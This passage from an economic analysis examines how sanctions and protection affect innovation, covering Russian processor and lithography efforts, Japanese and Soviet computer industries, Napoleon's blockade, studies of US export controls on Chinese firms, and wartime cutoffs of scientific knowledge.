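Supplies have since recovered a little through imports. In June 2026 CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* (2026) reported that MCST had resumed importing Elbrus processors after four years, from a manufacturer in an unnamed "friendly country". The report relies on four anonymous sources, and MCST has not commented. According to www1.ru's *"Elbrus" is back in service* (2026), the imports amount to thousands of the server chip and dozens of the smaller one, both made at 16 nm.

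China is the most likely source, because no other country friendly to Moscow has factories that can make 16 nm chips. But The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that Chinese manufacturers refuse such work for fear of American sanctions. One of them may have decided that a few thousand chips were worth the risk.

The Irtysh, another new line of processors sold as Russian, may not be Russian. In September 2026 the head of its maker, Tramplin Electronics, told ComNews' *Такого в стране ещё не делали — значит, сделаем первыми* (2026) that the company was shipping its first serial batches and had applied for the government's register of Russian products. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua argues that the chips look like ordinary processors from the Chinese company Loongson with Cyrillic lettering, mainly because a year is far too short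 to design a processor from scratch. Rules that favor domestic products give firms a reason to make imports look domestic. If dev.ua is right, Russian buyers are getting foreign chips with a local name, as East Germany did from South Korea in 1985.

Russia is also trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center has developed a lithography machine for 350-nm chips, which Intel was making in the mid-1990s. The first machine from series production was due to reach its customer in December 2026 (Dexter (2026), in *Россия запускает литографы в серию*). Its use is limited because Russia's main chipmakers, Mikron and Angstrem, already make 250 to 90 nm chips on smuggled machines from the Dutch company ASML (Tom's Hardware, *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*).

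Russia's 130-nm lithography machine, built jointly with Belarus, was to undergo acceptance tests by the end of 2026, and the industry ministry was choosing a contractor for a 90-nm machine, according to RIA Novosti's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026). The industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said that only the United States and Japan also make the type of laser the 130-nm machine uses. Shilov (2026), in *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, says the machine is 25 years behind modern equipment and thinks volume production is unlikely before 2029.

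The industry is looking to China again for the chips themselves. The chip group Element plans a factory in Tatarstan to make 55 to 40 nm chips, and later 28 nm chips, with Chinese "technology donors" (CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (2026)). The government aims to make most key types of military chip at home only by 2036, according to CNews' *Россия намерена выпускать чипы для военной промышленности на своей территории* (2026). A guaranteed military market has not made the existing firms financially healthy. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that profit from sales at Angstrem, an important defence supplier, fell 98% in 2025.

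### Which condition does the work

The table scores these four industries, the Soviet bloc and Brazil on the five conditions drawn from economic theory. "Yes" means the condition favoured the industry.

| | Access to foreign components and know-how | Sales close to frontier firms' | Rival domestic makers | Credible end date or export test | Slow-moving frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
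| Japan, 1960 to 1980s | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Level with IBM in mainframe hardware by the late 1970s |
| India, 1978 to 1991 | Mostly | No | Yes | No | No | Working machines based on imported chips; later success in software |
| Brazil, 1977 to 1992 | Yes, except for minicomputer designs | No | Yes | Only from 1990 | No | Typically three to five years behind on price |
| Soviet bloc, 1966 to 1991 | Little | No | Little | No | Partly | Mainframes seven to eight years behind |
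| East Germany (chips), 1977 to 1990 | Mostly covert | No | No | No | No | Advanced chips in tiny numbers at very high cost |
| Russia since 2022 | Little | No | Little | No | No | Processor supply collapsed, then partly resumed from abroad |

Access to foreign components and know-how is the best-supported explanation for why some protected industries innovated and others stagnated, mainly because of comparisons inside single countries. MCST had the same designers and state customers before and after February 2022, but its supply of processors stopped when it lost its foreign manufacturer. War and the other sanctions also hurt Russian firms, but they don't explain why finished chips stayed in Taiwan. India's engineers failed when they could not import memory but succeeded when they could import processors. Brazil's microcomputer makers, which had free access to foreign chips, outgrew its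 minicomputer makers.

East Germany's experience suggests that access to foreign technology has to include more than designs. Its engineers had Toshiba's designs but little help from anyone who had run a Toshiba production line, whereas Japanese firms had designs, legal permission to use them and American partners.

But access to foreign technology was not enough. Brazil and India had many rival firms building on foreign chips, and neither country caught up. Japan differed from them in at least three ways: it had a bigger market, its firms had a deadline they believed, and they were soon selling large computers abroad through partners such as Amdahl. The table cannot separate the effects of these differences. The speed at which the leading technology advanced explains less, since Japan and the Soviet bloc were trying to match the same IBM mainframes in the same years, with opposite results.

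### What six cases can show

Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. So few cases are most useful for ruling out explanations. Brazil, for example, refutes the idea that open access to foreign chips guarantees success. But because only Japan caught up, any feature peculiar to it can be mistaken for the cause, including some that the table omits, such as a large consumer electronics industry and its supply of trained engineers. The scores may also be biased by hindsight, since it's easy to call Japan's 1975 deadline credible knowing that the government kept to it.

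Relying on famous cases adds another problem, and its severity depends on how they became famous. Suppose that half of forty protected industries could buy foreign components, and that a quarter of each half caught up with the frontier, so access made no difference. If historians write about every success and a third of the failures, readers will see ten successes in twenty cases and think that catching up is twice as common as it is. But they will still see five successes in ten cases both with and without access, and correctly conclude that access did not matter.

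The bias is worse if historians choose cases by both outcome and access to foreign technology. Suppose they write only about successes in countries with access and failures in countries under embargo. Readers will then see five successes, all with access, and fifteen failures, all without it. Access will seem to explain every outcome even though it had no effect.

The six cases may lean that way. Japan's industry attracted attention because it frightened American competitors, and a member of Congress put the alleged conspiracy on the House record. The CIA studied Soviet computers because the Soviet Union was an enemy, and East Germany's chip is famous partly because of the spying and jokes associated with it.

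Access to foreign technology did not guarantee success in France or Britain. France began its Plan Calcul in 1966, after the United States had blocked the sale of large computers for the French nuclear weapons programme. The government created a company, CII, which could license American designs and sell to public buyers. It lost money, and in 1976 it merged with the French affiliate of the American firm Honeywell. Britain's ICL had government money, preference in public purchasing and free access to foreign parts. By 1981 it was turning to Fujitsu for chips, and in 1990 Fujitsu bought 80% of the company. Both countries backed a single company and set no fixed date for ending its privileges. This fits the idea that competition between firms and a deadline for ending protection mattered in Japan, though two more cases can't settle it.

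Comparisons within one country are less prone to this kind of bias. Whatever made Russia's processors well known applies equally to the years before and after TSMC stopped making them.

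## What studies of sanctioned and sheltered firms find

TSMC cut off Russia's processor makers so suddenly that comparing them before and after shows most of the effect. Most trade barriers work more slowly, and then the same comparison can mislead. Huawei spent 131.6 billion yuan on research in 2019, the year Washington put it on the Entity List, and 161.5 billion in 2022, according to figures in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025). The sanctions may have contributed to that 23% rise, but they may just as well have slowed the growth in Huawei's research spending, which had risen 70% between 2015 and 2018.

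Economists usually tackle this problem with difference-in-differences. They measure how much a group of firms affected by a barrier changed, then subtract the change in a similar group that the barrier did not affect. Suppose sanctioned firms go from 10 patents a year each to 18, while similar firms without sanctions go from 8 to 13. The gains are 8 and 5, so the estimated effect of the sanctions is 3 extra patents per firm per year. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the barrier. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the barrier. The method also assumes that the barrier did not affect the comparison group, which is often doubtful.

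### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

The best evidence on a sheltered industry comes from cotton spinning. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) uses Napoleon's blockade of British goods to test the infant-industry argument. Britain also banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, but French agents obtained blueprints and recruited some British mechanics. Even so, in 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. At the start of the blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

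Napoleon wanted to weaken Britain and had no particular wish to help French spinners. He disliked cotton because France had to import it raw. His troops kept British goods out of northern ports fairly well, but smugglers brought the goods into southern Europe through Gibraltar and Malta. British yarn therefore still reached southern France by much the same routes, but reached the north only after a long detour.

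Juhász reconstructed these routes from ship movements in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper, and converted them into equivalent kilometres over land. The average distance from London to a French department, or district, rose from 379 of these kilometres to 1,055. She then compared 88 departments in 1803 and 1812 with an equation of this form:

spindles per 1,000 people = department effect + year effect + γ × ln(distance to London) + error

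The department effect absorbs anything permanent about a place, such as its rivers, and the year effect absorbs anything that changed everywhere at once. The coefficient γ captures the effect of distance, which Juhász's 2015 working paper estimates at about 33. A department whose distance from London doubled therefore gained about 23 more spindles per 1,000 people than one whose distance stayed the same (33 × ln 2). The difference in gains between a heavily sheltered department and a lightly sheltered one was roughly the number of spindles the average department had in 1812. France traded less wool and leather with Britain, and those industries showed no such pattern, so the gains in spindles do not simply reflect a general boom in northern industry.

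The advantage lasted long after the blockade. Each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Spinning firms with more spindles nearby were also more productive. Sheltered departments had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but not in later years.

Juhász compared parts of France with one another, but France as a whole remained far behind Britain. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016), the economic history blogger pseudoerasmus quotes an estimate that French spinners in the late 1850s produced about 40% as much per worker as British spinners, which was roughly the British level of 1830. French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more than British, although French wages were more than a third lower.

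Protection was not temporary either, because France banned British textiles until 1860. The blogger suspects that the long ban helped keep French mills backward. Juhász replied that France seems unlikely to have moved into factory production so early without protection. These positions are compatible, because the blockade probably gave France a much larger cotton industry than it would otherwise have had, but that industry was still a generation behind.

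Cotton spinning was unusually easy to enter, which is another reason to heed Juhász's warning about applying her French results today. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and in the first years of the disruption nearly all the growth came from new firms. Few new firms can try to make advanced chips, because a plant costs $20 billion.

### The goods that Washington decided not to control

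The American rule of June 2007 on goods for military use in China gave economists a comparison group. A draft from July 2006 covered 77 categories. After exporters and others commented, officials reviewed each category for its military value, the size of American exports and its availability from other countries. They dropped 18 categories and controlled the other 59.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported at least one of the 59 before 2007 with those that had imported only goods from the 18. The data cover about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013. The comparison controls for permanent differences between firms and for anything that affected a whole county in a given year, such as a new local subsidy.

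The rule cut affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss.

The affected firms also increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, again relative to the comparison group. Applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1%, and those on other subjects by 41.6%. Private firms accounted for most of the response. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%.

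Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese firms that made the controlled goods and supplied the affected importers. After the rule, these suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, but this was an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm per year. The rate went from about one application a year for every fifty suppliers to about one for every eleven.

Even this may be an overestimate, because Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, after the period they studied. Those invoices would include a firm that successfully took up a controlled product after 2007 but not one that tried and gave up.

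The results for importers hold up better, though not all equally well. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, patents still rose clearly, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of patents later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that firms were merely filing copies of foreign inventions.

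Strategic patenting, in which firms file patents to gain a bargaining or legal advantage, may also explain these filings. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that Chinese makers of telecoms equipment and computers were especially prone to it during a boom from 2007 to 2011. The largest group of controlled goods was electrical machinery, including semiconductors, while the dropped goods were mostly other machinery and optical or surgical instruments. Firms that used electronic parts might therefore have filed more patents even without the American rule. Liu and colleagues partly deal with this by matching firms on their industry and earlier patents, but the boom began in the same year as the rule, so their effects are hard to separate.

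### Firms on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts named organisations, and most of the evidence on it is less hopeful for China. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 listed Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database. Their main estimates compare firms that Washington listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records.

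Listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison group. The decline was 14.0% when Cao and colleagues adjusted for quality, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it in the three years after publication. A patent with twice the average number of citations for its year, field and patent office counted as two.

Firms that had worked with American inventors before they were listed accounted for the whole decline. These firms had fewer American co-inventors after listing, while listed firms without such partners became slightly more likely to file patents. Cao and colleagues conclude that the loss of American collaborators was the main reason for the decline. This is plausible, but firms with American co-inventors probably also sold more abroad, and a firm that loses foreign customers has less reason to file patents there. Listed firms' international filings did fall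 significantly.

The damage was smaller for firms that already had the largest stock of good patents in their industry. Chinese firms that were not on the list but worked in the same technical fields also filed slightly fewer patents, as did firms in fields that build on the sanctioned ones. Firms in fields that supply ideas to the sanctioned ones filed slightly more, which fits the evidence from the 2007 rule that domestic suppliers gain when foreign ones leave.

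Several other economists have found that listing encourages research. Hu and others (2024) followed firms from 2013 to 2022 and found that listed firms raised their research intensity (research spending divided by total assets), while their number of patents changed little or not at all. Hayakawa and Yang, who describe that study, suspected that research intensity rose because assets fell. If a firm's assets shrink by 6% and its research spending stays the same, its research intensity rises by about 6%.

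Hayakawa and Yang studied manufacturing and information technology firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, matching firms on the Entity List with similar firms not on it. Research spending did not change by a statistically significant amount. Total assets fell by about 6% and government subsidies rose by about 23%. The journal version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), reports the same result for research spending.

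Their result on assets is fragile, since it disappeared when they used a different estimator. A statistically insignificant estimate is also weak evidence of no effect, especially with few sanctioned firms. Still, their study shows that a rise in research intensity does not reliably indicate more research.

The effects also depended on the type of listing. Washington reviews licence applications case by case for some listed firms and applies a presumption of refusal to the others. Firms in the case-by-case group built up inventories, probably because they feared tighter rules. Firms facing a presumption of refusal received more subsidies.

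Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that listing also reduced a firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%. It did not noticeably change the financial ratio they used to judge whether a firm was likely to survive. Their data cover 2012 to 2024 and include private companies. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government.

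A fall in revenue on this scale would slow learning by doing. With a 20% learning rate and no spillovers, a chipmaker that consistently sells 42% of what it otherwise would have ends up with unit costs about 32% higher. But some of the lost revenue may have moved to related companies. Albertson and colleagues could not systematically observe whether listed firms set up new entities to get around the restrictions, and any business moved to them would look like a loss in the data.

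### What the controls cost American suppliers

Export controls also reduce sales for the firms at the frontier. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers were added to US export control lists. In the weeks around the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total.

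These suppliers then lost revenue, profits and bank loans, and cut staff. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. Their capital spending did not change significantly, so there is little sign that they stopped investing in future products. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, and the study does not show how much research will be lost as a result.

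The suppliers also cut more ties than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75% more often than similar American exporters did, and they formed 60 to 68% fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest the suppliers feared a customer might resell their goods to a listed firm. The listed firms found new Chinese suppliers, and the non-American companies already selling to them earned more.

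This matters for the studies of listed firms because they use unlisted Chinese firms as comparison groups. If American suppliers also stopped selling to some of those firms, the barrier affected both groups. For example, if listing reduces a firm's patents by 15% and the general retreat of American suppliers reduces an unlisted firm's by 5%, the comparison will show a fall of only about 10%.

### Why the results disagree

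| Barrier and firms compared | Data from | Research spending | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 rule: importers of controlled goods and importers of dropped goods | 2000 to 2013 | Up 49%, but not significant in the matched sample | Up 41% |
| Entity List: listed firms and unlisted firms with similar patent records | 2006 to 2021 | Not measured | Down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| Entity List: Hu and others' comparison, without matching | 2013 to 2022 | Up as a share of assets | Little or no change |
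| Entity List: listed firms and matched firms on Chinese stock exchanges | 2015 to 2022 | No significant change | Not measured |

Some of these findings don't really conflict, because the barriers were so different. The 2007 rule cut firms off from particular goods, but they could still buy other American products, hire American engineers as consultants and sell abroad. A firm on the Entity List needs a licence for nearly anything American, and its foreign partners may leave even when the law lets them stay. It makes sense that a firm would invent around the loss of one input, and that losing many inputs and partners at once would make invention harder.

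Washington also chooses which firms to list, and Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised firms were more likely to be listed. Matching listed firms with similar unlisted ones helps only if researchers have data on whatever led Washington to list a firm, and military contracts may not appear in a firm's accounts.

Research spending and patents also measure different things. A company that has to recreate a tool it used to import will spend more on research and may patent some of the results, but it is replacing something it already had. Its spending can therefore rise while its products stay the same or get worse. This is one possible explanation for why research intensity rises while the number of patents stays flat.

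Patent counts are especially hard to interpret in China because local governments have long paid firms to file patents, so the number of applications partly reflects the size of the subsidy. Liu and colleagues counted both invention patents and utility models, a cheaper kind of patent for smaller improvements that Chinese examiners check much less thoroughly. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, and counted each invention once even if a firm filed it in several countries. A rise in utility models would therefore increase only Liu and colleagues' count.

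Adjusting for citations helps, but patent examiners and inventors tend to cite patents from their own country. Cao and colleagues therefore compared each patent with others at the same office. Patents also miss much of what matters in chipmaking, because many of the improvements that raise yields are process know-how that firms keep secret. A sanctioned firm has an extra reason for secrecy, since American officials can learn from its patent applications what it is working on. Some of the fall in listed firms' patents might reflect secrecy rather than less invention.

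The estimated percentages can depend on how economists handle firms that file no patents in a given year. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so they use substitutes such as adding one to every count before taking logs. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the estimated effect, but they tried three alternatives and still found a decline, which was larger in one of them. Liu and colleagues used a different substitute. They also found that affected firms were 2.8 percentage points more likely to file any patent, a more modest and probably more reliable figure than the 41.3%.

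State aid arrived along with the sanctions, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. If Beijing subsidizes a firm because Washington has listed it, a difference-in-differences estimate combines the harm from the listing with the help from the subsidy. The combined effect is the relevant one for an American official deciding whether to list a firm, but it doesn't show whether isolation itself makes firms inventive. Hu and others think subsidies were an important reason that listed firms did more research. If so, the same money might have produced a similar increase without sanctions.

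How long a study follows firms also affects what it finds. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, used data on publicly traded firms from 2010 to 2017 and found that controls hurt innovation at first and encouraged it later. The early harm came from worse imported inputs, smaller overseas sales and less money for research. State-owned firms and firms that relied heavily on imports suffered most. The delay could explain why Cao and colleagues found a decline, since many of their firms had been on the list for only a year or two. Hayakawa and Yang followed firms for just one year after the year of listing. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because research and patents rose within two years of the 2007 rule.

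The studies of research and patents have at most a few months of data from after the October 2022 chip controls, which are much harsher than the 2007 rule and target products for which China had few domestic substitutes. The 2007 evidence is a reasonable guide to what happens when a firm loses some parts it can eventually make or replace, but a weak guide to what happens when a chipmaker loses access to the best lithography machines.

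### The missing comparison with the frontier

All of these studies compare some Chinese or French firms with others in the same country. If the whole country falls behind, the comparison won't show it, because both groups fall behind together.

Suppose that in 2007 the products of both sanctioned and unsanctioned Chinese firms score 50 on some measure of quality, while the best foreign product scores 100. By 2013 the sanctioned firms have reached 80, the unsanctioned firms 70 and the foreign leader 200. A difference-in-differences estimate would correctly show that sanctions raised quality by 10 points, but the foreign leader's score has grown from 2 times that of the sanctioned firms to 2.5 times. If the sanctioned firms had improved more slowly than the unsanctioned ones, the estimate would show that sanctions had harmed them, even if both groups were catching up with the leader.

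Cao and colleagues measured how close each Chinese industry was to the frontier by calculating Chinese firms' share of the patents that Chinese and American firms had filed in all three of the American, European and Japanese patent offices. They found that listing did less harm in industries where China was closer to the United States, but they did not test whether listing had widened the gap.

The nearest thing to such a test concerns American tariffs. In *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of Chinese and American patent summaries to see how much inventors in the two countries were working on the same things. They gave rarer technical terms more weight, then measured how closely the weighted terms in a Chinese firm's patents matched those in American ones. The sample was Chinese firms listed on the stock market, before the trade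 war (2014 to 2017) and during it (2018 to 2021).

When American tariffs on a Chinese firm's products rose by 10 percentage points, the firm filed 10.9% fewer patents and spent 9.5% less on research. Its patents also became 2.6% less similar to American patents from the previous five years. Similarity fell most when compared with recent American patents and with those of the largest American patent holders in each field. Less productive firms diverged most from these large patent holders.

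Firms can become less similar to the leaders without falling behind them. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the drone maker DJI shifted some of its research from drones for American hobbyists to crop-spraying drones for farmers in Asia, Latin America and Europe. Those drones may be the best of their kind in the world. In Ma and colleagues' model, such changes in the customers firms serve explain only about a fifth of the divergence. The rest could come from losing touch with American technology, or from something else the model leaves out.

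The American tariffs closed a foreign market to Chinese firms rather than protecting them at home. China also raised its own tariffs on American goods during the trade war, but these had no significant effect on Chinese firms' patents or on how similar those patents were to American ones. This is evidence against the idea that protection at home makes firms more inventive, but it is weak because the steepest Chinese increases were on pork, fruit, nuts and aluminium.

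## How much invention depends on foreign research

Chinese patents became less like American ones during the trade war, perhaps partly because Chinese firms were losing touch with American research. A firm that can't buy a foreign machine can sometimes find another supplier, but a new discovery may have only one source. Governments rarely manage to cut off access to research, though, and the clearest example of such a cutoff began in 1914.

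### Science after 1914

German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the First World War, and scientists in the future Allied countries read German journals. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the wartime delays in delivering these journals, using the arrival dates that Harvard's library stamped on each issue. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists barred Germans and their former allies from most international conferences, and the boycott did not formally end until 1926.

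Iaria and colleagues identified the countries that produced the recent research cited in 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to research from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share going to research from home. They describe this as a decline of 85%, which overstates the fall in enemy citations because their measure also includes a rise in home citations. Their estimates imply that the enemy share roughly halved, from about 26% to 14%. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer work rather than refusing to cite it.

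The effect of losing access to enemy research in the First World War can be estimated by comparing fields that had depended on it with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to the best papers went to the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. The gap had not closed by the late 1920s, when German journals were again arriving almost as quickly as before the war.

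The best work declined most. In fields as dependent on enemy research as American biochemistry, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination, already small before the war, fell to roughly zero. Output also fell about twice as much for scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of foreign papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

Iaria and colleagues traced the effect on technology by searching for new words from scientific papers in patents granted 15 to 30 years later. The physicist Albert Hull, for example, put "magnetron" in the title of a 1923 paper, and the word later appeared thousands of times in American patents. Scientists who had lost access to enemy research coined fewer words that inventors later used.

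The war could have reduced output in other ways, but the results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for deaths and for fighting on a country's territory. They also saw the same pattern among fields within the United States, where there was no fighting. The harder problem is that the war and the boycott cut off journals and personal contact together, so the study can't separate the effects of losing each.

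### The science behind Chinese patents

A similar cut-off would hurt China only to the extent that its inventors still depend on foreign research. Citations measure that dependence poorly, because Chinese patents tend to cite Chinese-language papers and their citation records are sparse before 2010. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) compares wording instead. Chen and Esposito translated the titles and summaries of all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China, then looked for scientific phrases that also appeared in earlier papers. This connected 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers.

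Suppose a battery patent uses the phrase "copper redox", and 100 earlier papers also use it. If Chinese scientists led 26 of those papers and Americans led 17, the phrase adds 0.26 to China's total and 0.17 to America's. Adding up all the phrases gives each country's share of the science behind Chinese patents in a given year. Chen and Esposito also did the calculation with each phrase credited entirely to the country that published it first.

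| | China's share, 2000 | China's share, 2025 | US share, 2000 | US share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that use the patents' phrases | 1% | 26% | 32% | 17% |
| Same, in technologies that Washington considers critical | 2% | 24% | 31% | 18% |
| First use of phrases less than about ten years old | 7% | 46% | 21% | 12% |
| First use of older phrases | About 3% | 3% | About 41% | 41% |

China's share in the first row passed the American share in 2021. By 2025 China was ahead in AI and semiconductors, while the United States kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing. The result also held for papers in highly cited journals and for Huawei's patents.

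Even so, about three-quarters of the matching science in 2025 came from outside China. "Self-reliance" fairly describes only China's position towards the United States, and the term would be misleading if Europe and Japan joined a cut-off.

Matching phrases shows who has published on a subject, but not what an inventor read. China's share rises whenever Chinese scientists publish more papers, even if inventors keep learning from the same American textbook. Chinese publishing did grow enormously. Until 2018, the United States led the world in the kind of papers Chen and Esposito counted, but it has since fallen behind the European Union and China. They acknowledge that China's share is rising mainly because its scientists now publish heavily on ideas that began abroad.

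This matters less than it might seem for judging a future cut-off, because no American rule can take back an idea that hundreds of Chinese papers already explain. A cut-off would threaten access to new ideas, so the 46% is more relevant. That figure is also less certain, because it counts every new phrase equally, whether the phrase names a breakthrough or a minor variant of a known material. A Chinese laboratory that published a new compound and then patented it would raise China's share even if nobody else found the work useful. The paper records also stop in January 2024, so patents from 2025 could not be matched to the latest research, which is a serious gap in a field like AI.

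Citations make China look less independent. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that Chinese scientists are far more likely to cite American research than Americans are to cite Chinese research. If the lesson of 1914 still applies, a few outstanding foreign papers could also matter more than a country's average share suggests.

### Simulating a closed American border

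Foreign research also matters to the leader, the United States. Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, traced chains of citations from papers funded by the U.S. National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research, to the nearest patent. About 360,000 papers led to a patent, typically in three steps and after about eight years. Most chains began in the United States and most ended in a patent with an American inventor, but scientists abroad wrote 56% of the papers in between.

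Esposito then deleted citations that crossed the American border, at random and in growing numbers, and let each broken chain reconnect by the shortest route left. The measure of productivity was:

productivity = chains ending in American patents / American papers along those chains

| Border-crossing citations deleted | Chains ending in American patents | American productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Down 11% | Down 9% |
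| All | Down 16% | Down 50% |
| All, critical technologies only | Down 20% | Down 48% |

In the simulation, productivity falls by 48%, but the number of chains that reach American patents falls by only a fifth. Most of the drop in productivity comes from how Esposito defined it. Before the closure, Americans write about 55% of the intermediate papers on these chains, and after it they have to write all of them. That change alone would lower productivity by about 45%, even if every chain survived at its original length. The simulation is therefore better evidence that Americans would have to do much more research themselves than that they would invent half as much.

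Simulated chains also reconnect instantly through existing papers, while real scientists have to find the alternatives, so the simulations probably understate the harm from a partial closure. After 1914, citations to enemy research only halved, yet American biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to American biologists'.

Other features of the method push the estimate up. An invention may cite a paper it didn't need, and scientists who lose access to a foreign result may discover it themselves. Esposito's simulation can't account for rediscovery because it only rearranges papers that already exist. It also starts from American-funded research, so it doesn't measure how much China would lose from a closed border.

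### Patent filings after the 2018 tariffs

The trade war between the United States and China was a milder test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, counted the patent applications that applicants from each country filed in the other each month from 2015 to 2020, across 39,076 narrow fields of technology. After the first American tariffs in January 2018, American applications in China fell by about 5% overall, while Chinese applications in the United States hardly changed.

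Yang and colleagues then used a statistical procedure to sort fields into three groups by how much applications had changed. American applications in China dropped steeply in about 12% of fields, and Chinese applications in the United States did so in about 9%. They estimate that applications in these fields fell by about 44% and 36% respectively, though the estimates vary widely between statistical models. The affected fields depended more on basic science, and China tended to be closer to the United States in them. They conclude that American policy tightly restricted a few technologies and left the rest alone.

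That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Applications in narrow fields rise and fall, so sorting fields by how much they changed will produce some with large declines even if policy had no effect. The same procedure found a group of fields in which Chinese applications in the United States rose almost as much as they fell in the hardest-hit group. Yang and colleagues checked their result against fields picked at random, but those fields were not selected for having declined. A better check would repeat the sorting around a date when policy did not change.

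Patent applications abroad are also a poor measure of how much engineers there read foreign research. A company applies for a Chinese patent to stop others from using its invention in China, and it may not bother if tariffs have reduced its sales there. Chinese engineers can still read its American patent, which is public.

### What China can still read

AI research has remained unusually open. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Researchers in the United States and China mention models from the other country in their papers. Chinese developers relied heavily on American models such as Meta's Llama, and researchers at American companies worked with Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. But American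 patents almost never mention the Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use them but prefer not to say so in legal documents.

Jin and colleagues also argue that American controls pushed China towards openness. Around the time of four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024, developers in China copied open AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub more often, by about one extra copy a week for every seven projects. The increase among American developers was less than a tenth as large. But Jin and colleagues guessed each developer's location from the time of day, and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China. Many of the developers they counted as Chinese could have been in India or Europe.

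They also found that after the October 2022 chip controls, Chinese researchers increased their output of papers on making AI run with less computing power, relative to American researchers. The theory of directed technical change predicts this response when computing power becomes scarce. However, the comparison used numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's research, so some of the increase may reflect the overall growth of Chinese AI publishing.

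Soviet computer engineers were much more isolated than Chinese AI researchers are, because secrecy and travel limits kept most of them from meeting the people whose manuals and journals they read. Iaria and colleagues cite research showing that Western books were rarely translated into the languages of communist countries until the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese AI researchers can read an American paper the day it appears, run the code and publish an improvement that Americans will read. The Soviet record is therefore a poor guide to how quickly Chinese AI software will develop.

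Reading papers does not fully replace contact with people, even in an open field. Esposito cites a study of computer science conferences where a scheduling clash made people 62.5% less likely to cite the talk they missed, although they could presumably have read the paper afterwards. Contact between Chinese and American scientists is becoming harder. Their tendency to work together has weakened since 2015, according to *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, and Chen and Esposito list American proposals to restrict it further, including a Senate bill from May 2026. Cao and colleagues thought the loss of American collaborators was the main reason firms on the Entity List filed fewer patents.

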